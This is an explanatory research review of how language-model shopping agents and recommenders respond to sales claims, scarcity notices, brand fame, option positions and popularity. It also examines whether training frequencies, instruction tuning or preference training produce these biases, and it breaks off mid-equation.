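| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
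| Nova Micro | 44% | 3.7 | over 110 | over 110 | 1.9 | over 110 |

The very large price-equivalents for Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, mainly show that it ignores prices. They make it look like the most suggestible of the six models, and it still favoured the best-selling headphones when they cost more than twice as much as the others. But it also picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time, whether the price gap was 10% or 80%. The price-equivalent is the claim's pull divided by the model's sensitivity to price, so even a weak claim gets a very large price-equivalent when that sensitivity is close to zero.

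Comparisons are safer between models that respond to price in a similar way. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B almost never chose the more expensive of two otherwise identical products, but the 10,000-customer claim was worth about 13% to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B and only 1.8% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. *A Cue's Hidden Price* attributes Claude Sonnet 4.6's low figure for experts to its steep response to price. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o responds at least as steeply and its figure for experts is 12 times higher.

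The estimated value of a claim also depends on how the results are averaged. For the 10,000-customer claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6's median across six product pairs was 10.0%, but pooling the pairs gives 1.8%. The pooled figure is lower because on some pairs the model almost immediately stopped choosing the product with the claim, which pulled the combined share below half. A single number for this model doesn't show how much the claim's value varied by product, from nothing to more than 26%.

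None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the figures may not apply to today's leading agents. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested with the full set of claims, dates from 2024.

### Jev, a model that writes no text

The language models in the audit all answered by generating "Left" or "Right". To test whether this affected the results, the researchers repeated the audit with Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Software sends Jev the state of an application and a question of a fixed type, and Jev returns a structured answer with probabilities, as AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) explains. The application can then act on the answer if its probability is high and defer otherwise.

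Counting wins was just as uninformative for Jev, which chose the product with the cue in every equal-price trial for four different cues, although their price-equivalents on headphones ranged from 1.5% to 16.6%. In other respects, Jev's preferences differed from those of the text models. The 10,000-customer claim was worth 2.0%, the 100,000-customer claim 15.4%, and a recommendation from audio experts 1.5%. Jev was indifferent between "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". It rejected a coffee machine recommended by audio experts in all 144 equal-price trials, whereas GPT-4o slightly preferred it.

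Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo decline to attribute the differences to training or architecture. Almeida (2026) says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that TypeSafe built Jev's new architecture, sampler and training method (Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions) together, so a comparison with GPT-4o can't separate their effects.

The input format also made a large difference. When the researchers sent Jev the same product cards as structured data instead of the chat prompt, the effect of the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% on headphones and from 1.6% to more than 26% on coffee machines. The gap between Jev's results in the two formats was about as large as the gap between Jev and GPT-4o.

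### The comparison with human shoppers

Unlike the price audit, ABxLab had human participants, and it let agents behave more like real shoppers. Cherep and colleagues opened two product pages in separate browser tabs and told the agent to put the best product in the cart. The agent could scroll and switch tabs, and it wrote out its reasoning before each action. In two-thirds of the trials, the researchers added a one-line message under one product's name. The ten messages included the two sales claims, an endorsement from the review site Wirecutter, two scarcity notices and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free".

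Thirty people from an online panel each made 50 choices between the same pairs of products. A message made them 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The increase was 30.7 points for GPT-4o and 37.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 7.7 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.4 for Llama 4 Maverick. Eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people did, and the other nine responded less strongly. The average across the models was about 15 points.

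That gap is much smaller than the study's largest figures suggest. The highest, 62.1 points for GPT-4o, comes from trials in which the two products had the same rating and price, but people took part only in trials with ordinary differences between products. On one set of pairs with equal ratings, the messages moved GPT-5 by 21.7 points, and by 53.3 points when the prices were equal too. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents tend to decide by rating, then by price, and that a message has the most effect when neither decides the choice. People might also rely more on a message when ratings and prices are equal, but nobody tested that.

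The comparison is also complicated because the models choose more consistently than people do. Most of them ran at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates slight preferences, while differences in taste among the 30 people flatten their average response. Dividing the effect of a message by the effect of price corrects for some of this, as it did for the badge. Among people, being the cheaper product raised a product's chances of being chosen by 9.4 points, about as much as a message did. The two effects were also roughly equal for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, while for GPT-5 a message had about half the effect of a lower price. The human price effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but it gives no sign that these models overvalue messages relative to price more than people do.

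The agents differed clearly from people in how they responded to ratings. A higher rating raised a product's chances by 5 points among people, but by more than 30 points in 14 of the 17 models and by 81 points in o4-mini. Star ratings are often a poor guide to objective quality, as Cherep and colleagues note, so this bias may be the more harmful one.

The human data provide little evidence about sales claims in particular, because the 9.9 points are an average over all ten messages and most of it seems to come from the Wirecutter endorsement.

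### Why "Only 1 left" works in one test and fails in another

Scarcity, another of Cialdini's principles of persuasion, is a common marketing tactic. In the price audit, "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6% to GPT-4o and no more than 2% to any model that responded to the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the scarce headphones, choosing them in only 19% of equal-price trials. The low values fit the results from ACES, in which a scarcity notice never helped a product. They are also defensible, because low stock is almost no evidence of whether the headphones are good.

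RandomBench, a benchmark from June 2026, seems to contradict this. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 choices between equivalent options, told them to pick at random, and repeated each choice 50 times. Most of the models strongly preferred an option labelled "Only 1 left", and every model converged on one labelled "Recommended". Most also favoured the option with the highest popularity count, though some favoured the least popular one.

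Price explains much of the contradiction. GPT-4o also chose the scarce headphones in 95% of trials when the prices were equal, and GPT-4o mini did so in 88%. Their preference was consistent but so small that a price premium of less than 2% cancelled it. RandomBench has no prices or other differences that could outweigh such a preference, so it measures something close to the share of choices an option gets when prices are equal. In ABxLab, both scarcity notices also had a significant average effect when ratings and prices were the same.

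The instructions differ as well. When a model is recommending headphones to a customer, it may consider whether the stock level matters and recognise a pressure tactic. If it has to pick at random with its reasoning switched off, it may settle on whatever stands out. Another RandomBench item showed four roses that were identical except that one was blurred by an amount people wouldn't normally notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 trials. "Only 1 left" might also attract a model because it is the odd one out, even if the model doesn't treat scarcity as a sign of value.

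This doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided scarce headphones even at equal prices. Both studies tested the model, and it may have been one of the exceptions in RandomBench. The wording also differed, and one item left is scarcer than a few. Testing "Only 1 left" in the price audit and "Only a few left in stock" in RandomBench would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the task.

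RandomBench is useful as a test of bias because its instructions were clearly to choose at random. A model that took the "Recommended" option every time was therefore failing to follow instructions, even if the label might be informative elsewhere. But the same models often failed to be random even without such a label. When asked for a random whole number between −10 and 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same number every time. With four empty options, most models favoured C.

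### What labels and positions do on their own

A preference for option C is a serious problem for anyone testing sales claims, because the claim has to appear on some option, in some position. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, measured the strength of such preferences in 59 language model versions. In one task, models chose among four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, shown in varying order. One version of Cohere's Command chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, regardless of its position. Grok 3 chose the first label listed in all 50 of its answers.

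In 743 of 1,053 tests of this kind, some with meaningful labels, the models' choices were significantly uneven. Position mattered in 477 of 711 tests, with the models favouring the first option in 266 and avoiding it in 211. Many of the preferences may be slight, because there were no wrong answers and the requested temperature was 0. But a slight preference is enough to decide between two matched products, the kind of choice most tests of sales claims offer.

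Researchers therefore need to swap the positions. In the price audit, the 10,000-customer claim was worth 16.2% to GPT-4o when attached to the first product and 10.1% when attached to the second. A study that always put the claim first would have overstated its average value by about a quarter. Researchers also can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract it everywhere, because GPT-4o favoured the first option in the price audit but, in ABxLab, favoured the product it had viewed second by 26.5 points when ratings were equal.

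Swapping the order of the products can also hide a model's position bias. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product in about 97% of the price audit's trials. Since the claim was on the first product half the time, the model picked the product with the claim in close to 50% of trials, as if it had compared the products and found them equally good. Reporting the two orders separately reveals the bias, which is why the researchers excluded the model from their comparisons.

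If the options have names or letters, those also need to rotate, independently of position. Otherwise, a study of Command could attribute a preference for the label RV to the claim that accompanied it. Adding a neutral sentence to the rival product's description tests whether the model prefers longer descriptions. Giving identical products different prices tests whether it responds to price at all.

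The remaining control is to repeat the same prompt exactly. Satla and Nagaraj gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions with objective answers, then asked them again with different option labels. It scored 39 both times, but 11 of its answers had changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers also changed when they repeated the original prompt word for word, so the 11 changes can't all be attributed to the new labels.

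## How frequency in training text becomes a preference for the familiar

A model's preference for famous names has to come from its training. A model trained only to predict the next word would pick up the human habit of following the crowd, even if no developer intended it.

### Why prediction copies the proportions of the text

Suppose that many training texts reach the same point, that a share $p_i$ of them continue with word $i$, and that the model gives this word the probability $q_i$. Each time word $i$ comes next, training charges the model a penalty of $-\ln q_i$, called the log loss. The average penalty is

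$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model. The second sum is never negative, because $\ln x \le x-1$ gives $\sum_i p_i \ln (q_i/p_i) \le \sum_i (q_i - p_i) = 0$. It is zero only when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, whether or not those proportions reflect good judgement.

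Suppose a story describes two neighboring restaurants, one full and one empty, and the next sentence begins "They went into the". If 70% of such texts continue with "full" and 30% with "empty", a model that gives "full" a probability of $q$ has an expected loss of $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. The loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 1.39 at $q = 0.99$, with a minimum of 0.61 at $q = 0.7$. Training therefore moves the model toward the frequency in the text, whether its preference for "full" is too weak or too strong.

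If the finished model gives the full restaurant a 70% probability, how often it sends the diners there depends on how the program picks words. Sampling at temperature 1 sends them there 70% of the time, sampling at 0.7 raises that to 77%, and always taking the likeliest word raises it to 100%. A model that has accurately learned a moderate human preference can therefore act on it every time, so a model that follows the crowd more often than people do has not necessarily learned a stronger preference. Later training can also sharpen the probabilities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) cites several studies that found a loss of diversity in models' output, particularly after fine-tuning or preference training, in areas from political opinion to creative writing.

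An important limit of this argument is that the 70% is a share of sentences, not of diners, and what people write can differ a good deal from what they do. Hardly anyone writes about buying their usual toilet paper, while someone who finds a wonderful empty restaurant may post about it at length. Sellers write much of the text about products and have an incentive to claim that everyone is buying them. A model could therefore learn a stronger or weaker tendency to follow the crowd than people actually have. A mention also isn't necessarily a recommendation, since a warning about a product repeats its name as often as praise does.

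### From mentions to a sense of fame

Most developers keep their training text private, which makes it hard to check whether frequent mentions lead a model to treat something as popular, but the training text for the OLMo family of models is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products across all 7.4 trillion tokens of that text (a token is a word or part of one). They repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular and used the answers to rank the names. The rank correlation between popularity and number of mentions was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one.

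Those figures make the theory look stronger than it is, because the researchers tested only very common and very rare names. For each type of name, they drew 5,000 at random and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. A model that could tell the two groups apart but ordered the names within each group at random would score 0.75. Within the groups, the larger model's correlation averaged 0.51 for the common names and 0.31 for the rare ones. For products alone, it was 0.43 for the common names and 0.48 for the rare ones. Frequency evidently matters, but it leaves much of the ranking within each group unexplained.

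Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow real-world popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. They compare both the judgements and the page views with mentions in the training text, but they don't report a comparison of the judgements with the page views, which the conclusion also needs.

A model is right to call a famous product popular, but it is biased if the product's fame affects its answers to questions that aren't about popularity.

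### Famous wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions test this preference cleanly, because an answer's fame has no bearing on whether it is correct. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PopMCQ, a benchmark built from 12,210 factual questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and a program ranked them by Wikipedia page views and assembled six versions of the question. The first five versions keep the right answer and change only the three wrong ones. In the sixth, "None of the above" is correct. The table shows averages for 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters.

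| Wrong answers offered | Accuracy | Correlation between being right and the fame of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 42.5% | −0.29 |
| The three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% | −0.88 |
| Three of graded fame, all more famous than the right answer | 42.4% | −0.75 |
| The most famous, plus two of medium fame | 40.1% | −0.57 |
| Three less famous than the right answer | 43.3% | +0.19 |
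| The most famous and two obscure ones, with "None of the above" correct | 14.5% | −0.48 |

The study's main evidence, a correlation of −0.88, is almost no evidence that famous names attract the models. Every wrong answer is more famous than the right one, so any error has to be a famous choice. If the four options had the same spread of fame on every question, a model that guessed blindly would get a correlation of −0.77. One that was right 43.8% of the time and spread its errors evenly would get −0.91, which is stronger than the real models' average. The correlation stays nearly constant from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that the bias survives scaling.

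Accuracy is a fairer measure, and it barely changes. The open models did slightly better against the three most famous wrong answers than against random ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that world-famous names are sometimes easy to rule out because they don't fit the question, which could hide a real pull toward famous names. Differences in plausibility could also create the appearance of a pull. In the fourth version, accuracy fell by about two points, but the two wrong answers of medium fame may have been more plausible. Fame was only weakly correlated with plausibility as GPT-4o scored it, but a small difference in plausibility is enough to matter when the effects are this small.

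The abstract also reports that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time. That figure matches the result for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one of the four sets of questions, and it counts choices of the two most famous options. The average across all models and questions was 53.6%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The effect is larger than that comparison suggests, because a model with 43.8% accuracy and evenly spread errors would choose those two options only 37% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 95% of the errors went to the two most famous wrong answers, instead of the expected 67%.

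Those counts may be wrong, however. In this version, the right answer should never be one of the two most famous options, so a model's accuracy and its share of top-two choices shouldn't add up to more than 100%. In the results for commercial models, they add up to 109% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 108% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either some numbers are wrong or the right answer to some questions was among the two most famous options.

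The accuracy figures for these models, if sound, are the best evidence in the study. On 874 questions that require several steps of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% with random wrong answers to 58.7% with the most famous ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. When the right answer was the most famous option, they scored 67.3% and 64.6%. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, lost 5.6 points. These differences are too large to be due to chance, and the study's design doesn't guarantee them as it does the correlation.

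Some errors disappear when the right answer becomes the famous one. This is also evidence, though weaker than the study claims. Of the errors the open models made when the wrong answers were the three most famous ones, 29% disappeared in that version. But 27% disappeared when the wrong answers were random, and blind guessing would correct 25%. The true effect may be larger, because the program used random wrong answers whenever a question had too few obscure ones. It probably did so often, since otherwise the +0.19 in the table would be strongly positive, for the same built-in reason that the −0.88 is strongly negative.

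A further test used only questions that a model had already answered correctly without seeing any options. When the wrong options were the most famous ones, five models got 52% of these questions right. The drop is large, but without a comparison using the same questions and random wrong answers, we can't tell how much of it fame caused. The sixth version suggests that fame has a modest effect. The models picked the most famous name 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time. If they had spread their remaining choices evenly among the names, the most famous would have received 30%. PopMCQ thus supports a real but small effect, and the large gains that the study reports for its correction method, PopDebias, don't show that the original bias was equally large.

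### What a known brand is worth

Shopping questions have no single correct answer, but researchers can test the effect of a brand name by making products identical except for the brand name. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. They discarded invented names that returned more than 100 search results or that the models seemed to know. Every product on a list had the same ingredients, the same price, 4.5 stars and 5,000 reviews. The customer was a young programmer with oily skin who wrote in English or Chinese.

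The real brand won all 670 valid trials, whereas a model with no brand preference would have chosen it about 67 times. A smaller test with USB cables and batteries gave the same result for Anker and Duracell. As with sales claims at equal prices, a perfect score shows that the preference is consistent but not how strong it is. To measure its strength, the researchers paired the real brand with one invented brand and improved the invented brand's offer.

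When the offers were identical, the invented brand won about 5% of the time. The smallest improvement Chu and Hou tested raised that to 64% for ratings, 67% for price and 80% for the number of reviews. They estimate, by linear interpolation between these points, that the known name is worth 0.075 stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. The discount is a price-equivalent of roughly 8%, below GPT-4o's 13% for a best-seller claim on headphones. When the invented brand was clearly better all round, the real one won only 3% of the time.

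The 0.075-star figure is an average across three models that differ too much for it to describe any one of them. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini 3 Flash and 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude, it won no more than about 43% even with a much larger rating advantage, so for that model the known name outweighed every rating difference tested.

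Choosing the known brand is easy to defend when the offers are equal. This is Gigerenzer's recognition heuristic, and a product with 5,000 reviews is a little suspicious if the company behind it doesn't appear in the training text. Chu and Hou argue that the models really prefer known brands and are not merely wary of unknown ones, because a small advantage for the unknown brand is enough to change the choice. But a small advantage would also be enough to overcome mild wariness.

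In one of the study's own checks, EltaMD, the real sunscreen brand, appeared in at most 20% of the top-five lists that the models produced in Chinese. It still beat the nine invented names in every Chinese trial. Being known at all seems to have been enough to win, so the result doesn't show whether more mentions bring more recommendations. Testing that would require a comparison between real brands of unequal fame.

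#### Which claims beat the name

A second experiment kept the two offers identical but added a marketing claim to the invented brand's description. The table shows how often the invented brand was then chosen. The last column gives the improvement in rating that would have had the same effect as the claim.

| Claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All | Worth in stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
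| Authority | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Social proof | 7% | 69% | 81% | 51% | 0.08 |
| Comparison with dearer products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 13% | 0.01 |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 12% | 0.01 |
| Fear of loss | 0% | 25% | 2% | 10% | 0.01 |

The wording of the claims partly explains the clear split between evidence and sales pressure. The authority claim cited dermatologists and a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. The models could not detect that the trial was fictitious, and a real one would be a good reason to prefer the product. The social-proof claim said that the product had thousands of positive reviews and that 92% of users had seen an improvement within four weeks. The second statement is a claim about whether the product works, so the 51% overstates the effect of popularity alone. Claude's 7% is consistent with the price audit, in which the same model gave little weight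 to most sales claims.

Stronger language didn't always help. Adding a Stanford laboratory, an award and a 97% recommendation rate to the authority claim raised the invented brand's share to 93% with GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 55% to 9% with Claude. Adding social proof to the ordinary authority claim also lowered the brand's share with Claude, to 21%.

The oddest result was that the real brand lost fewer recommendations when more invented brands made the authority claim. On lists of ten where the real brand didn't make the claim, its share fell from 100% to 20% with one rival that did, but recovered to 55% with three, 75% with six and 94% with all nine. A conditional logit predicts the opposite. If one rival with a clinical trial beats the known brand four times out of five, nine such rivals should leave it with less than 3%. Perhaps the claim worked mainly by making one product stand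 out. Or perhaps nine brands citing the same trial looked like copies of an advertisement, in which case ignoring them was sensible. Invented brands without the claim were never recommended in the 1,414 trials in which a competitor had it.

Fame also doesn't help a product that the model never sees. In a small follow-up, a separate program first selected the five descriptions that best matched the customer's request, regardless of brand. The real product was never among the five unless a rival's authority claim happened to change the order.

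### Books, songs and films

Popularity bias is harder to judge in recommendations of things to read or watch. Popular books are popular partly because many people like them, so a good recommender should suggest them more often than chance would. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with conventional recommender systems. They gave the models lists of items that real users had liked, asked for 50 suggestions, and counted how many interactions each of the top ten had in the users' data.

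GPT-4's suggestions averaged 40 interactions for books, 102 for music and 96 for films. Random picks averaged 6, 32 and 22, and a list of the most popular items averaged 138, 348 and 182. The fairest comparison is with the most accurate system that learned from other users' behaviour, whose suggestions averaged 44, 153 and 100. GPT-4's suggestions were slightly less popular than that system's for books and films, and a third less popular for music. GPT-4 was also far more accurate on books.

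Both models are now old, and GPT-4 may have memorised much of the film data. Di Palma and colleagues cite an estimate of 81% for a related MovieLens collection. Other summaries of the field disagree about whether language models show more or less popularity bias than traditional systems. Chu and Hou list a 2024 film study that found more, while *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites recent work that found less. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) concludes that the bias persists, based on how common the items are in right and wrong predictions. That comparison can show that models struggle with obscure items without showing that they prefer famous ones.

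*Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a music agent in live use on the Chinese platform NetEase Cloud Music. One of the two failures that shaped its design was that requests with too many conditions produced generic popular songs. For example, someone who asked for a quiet Icelandic duet about winter might get a chart hit. This suggests that popularity serves as a fallback, much like brand name in a choice between identical creams.

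The strongest evidence against a simple link between frequency and preference comes from Jee and Shaw's *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked eight models from four companies which of two films they preferred, 20,000 times each. Some of the 200 films were box-office hits missing from critics' lists, and others were on the lists but had earned little. The acclaimed films had a median of about 26,000 votes on IMDb, compared with 313,000 for the hits. When an acclaimed film was paired with a hit, every model chose the acclaimed film more often, between 66% and 88% of the time. A preference for whatever people mention most should have favoured the hits. Within each company, the larger model favoured the acclaimed films more.

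Among films with similar ratings, age and critical standing, the models still chose the more visible ones, those with more votes, somewhat more often. But a film's average rating predicted their choices better than its number of votes did, so what people write about a film seems to matter more than how much they write.

This fits the log-loss argument because the model learns how texts continue from a particular point, and total mentions are a poor guide to that. Sentences that compare films come largely from critics and enthusiasts, who rarely rank *Cars 2* above *Yojimbo*. The study can't confirm this explanation because it didn't examine the training text, and human ratings in later training could have produced the same preference.

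Asking a different question can also change which films rank highest. Rewording the question about preference left the rankings largely intact, but when Jee and Shaw asked four of the models what they would recommend to a general audience, the new rankings correlated at only about 0.3 with the original ones. A user who asks for "a good film for tonight" hasn't said which of the two rankings to use.

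## Which stage of training sets the biases

Pretraining text can explain why a model favours famous names, but most assistants also go through instruction tuning and preference training, and a bias could enter at any stage. The stage matters to developers because they can replace a set of example answers or ratings far more cheaply than they can repeat pretraining. Two studies with three authors in common appear to disagree about which stage is responsible.

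### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared three families of language models before and after instruction tuning, testing each for three errors well known in human psychology.

The decoy effect is a shopping error. If a shop sells a cheap, basic phone and a better, more expensive one, adding a third phone that is worse than the second but costs more leads more people to buy the second, although nobody wants the third. The certainty effect concerns gambles. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but choose the $3,000 when both chances are four times higher, because it is then guaranteed. Belief bias means judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion sounds true. In "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent", the conclusion sounds true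 but doesn't follow from the premises.

For each error, the bias score is how often a model gave the target answer with the misleading element present, minus how often it gave that answer without the element. A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction. The arrows in the table run from the pretrained model to its tuned versions.

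| Models | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy next to the cheaper product | Decoy next to the dearer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 | −0.05 → −0.03 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 | −0.15 → 0.20 | 0.02 → −0.18 |
| GPT-3 → davinci-002 → davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.55 → 0.65 | −0.17 → −0.08 → 0.08 | −0.15 → −0.13 → −0.02 |

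The certainty and belief scores rose in every model family, though not every rise was statistically significant. The certainty score nearly tripled from davinci-002 to davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI has not published exactly how its models differ, so the T5 and Mistral comparisons give clearer evidence about instruction tuning. The decoy results are mixed. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so a decoy had little room to increase that share.

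The pretrained models' low bias scores don't show that they were free of bias. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 almost always picked whichever option came last. A model that answers by position ignores the decoy and the prices, so its bias score is close to zero or erratic. Similarly, in the logic test, belief bias rose along with accuracy across the three GPT-3 models, perhaps because a model has to follow an argument to some extent before the conclusion can mislead it. *Instructed to Bias* leaves open whether the biases began in pretraining.

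### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning with a method they call cross-tuning. They started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset associated with each. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They finetuned each model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds to vary details such as the order of the examples, which produced 12 models.

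They then measured 32 biases in each model. If instruction data determines the biases, OLMo and T5 should have similar biases after training on the same dataset. If pretraining determines them, the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases even after training on different datasets. The table shows four of the biases, averaged over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
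|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Bandwagon effect | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The framing effect, a change of answer when only the wording changes, and belief bias both depend strongly on the pretrained model. The halo effect, in which one good trait improves the judgement of everything else, depends on the combination of pretrained model and finetuning data. OLMo showed more of it after finetuning on Tulu-2 than on Flan, while T5 showed less.

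To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which grouping put similar models together. Their main measure is the silhouette score. For each model, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group. The silhouette is the average over all models of

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

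A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a value near 0 means the groups overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. A clustering algorithm that could choose any two groups also reached 0.104.

Pretraining clearly matters more than instruction data in this comparison, but its silhouette score of 0.104 is still close to zero. Two models with the same pretraining were on average only 11% closer together than two with different pretraining. For instruction data the figure was 4%. Pretraining's advantage also shrinks in a more detailed analysis that uses the models' scores on individual scenarios instead of one average per bias. The silhouette scores there were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data. Both were statistically significant, so the instruction data did have some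 effect.

Of the 32 biases, the bandwagon effect (adopting a belief or action because others have) is the most closely related to popularity cues, and it shows no clear pattern. The averages for OLMo and T5 differ by about 0.02 and those for the two datasets by about 0.06, and the researchers treat any difference below 0.088 as noise. Scores varied more between seeds, with T5 trained on Tulu-2 scoring 0.02, 0.10 and 0.31 in its three runs. The general conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining may therefore not hold for the bandwagon effect.

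The tuning method may also have exaggerated the role of pretraining. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a smaller set of added ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models made at least 85% of the usual gain on a test of general knowledge, but they matched the biases of the original tuned models less closely. The original Flan-T5, whose developers adjusted all its weights, had a bandwagon score of 0.25, while the three LoRA versions averaged 0.01. Across all the biases, the correlation between the original and the LoRA versions was 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo.

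Repeating the test with six models that other groups had fully tuned avoids this problem. Three started from Llama-2 and three from Mistral, and each was tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. On individual scenarios, the silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by pretraining and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. The direction matches the earlier result, but there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten.

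The relative importance of two causes also depends on how much each one varies in the experiment. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their training text, and the measured effect of pretraining includes all of these differences. Tulu-2 and Flan, by contrast, are both ordinary datasets for making a model helpful. A dataset full of answers that recommend the best-seller might have had a larger effect than any difference between OLMo and T5. All four pretrained models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

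### How both results can hold

*Instructed to Bias* compares models with their earlier versions, while *Planted in Pretraining* compares tuned models with one another. Tuning can strengthen biases in most models while pretraining determines which biases each model has.

Before tuning, OLMo and T5 showed almost no belief bias on valid arguments, scoring 0.04 and −0.03. Their developers' own tuning produced a large bias in each, in opposite directions, with OLMo scoring −0.32 and T5 scoring 0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning datasets, OLMo stayed negative and T5 stayed positive. Something in the pretrained models evidently decided the direction of the bias, even though the bias was barely measurable before tuning.

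This could happen if a pretrained model has a bias but rarely considers the options it is asked to choose between. Suppose a guarantee would shift a model's choices by 30 percentage points whenever the model considered the options, but the model does so in only one case in ten and otherwise picks by position. Its bias score would be $0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.03$. Instruction tuning that taught it to consider the options every time would raise the score to 0.30 without changing how it weighs a guarantee.

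Mistral's results look much like this. Its certainty score was 0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.29 after. When the researchers gave the untuned model a few examples of unrelated choices, such as a white shirt or a black one, its score rose to 0.31. The examples showed only what an answer looks like, yet they brought out as much bias as tuning had. But the other pretrained models' scores stayed low with such examples, so this explanation doesn't cover every case. In those models, tuning may have created the bias or brought out one that a few examples couldn't.

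Developers' updates also suggest that later training matters. One update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference between the rows of the mock shop. Google probably didn't repeat pretraining for it, though the company hasn't said what changed.

### Why preference training multiplies existing tendencies

In preference training, the starting model's habits and the raters' preferences combine in a way that mathematics can describe exactly. The reward model, which learns to predict ratings, gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

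$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

so a 70/30 split among raters corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The developers then look for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

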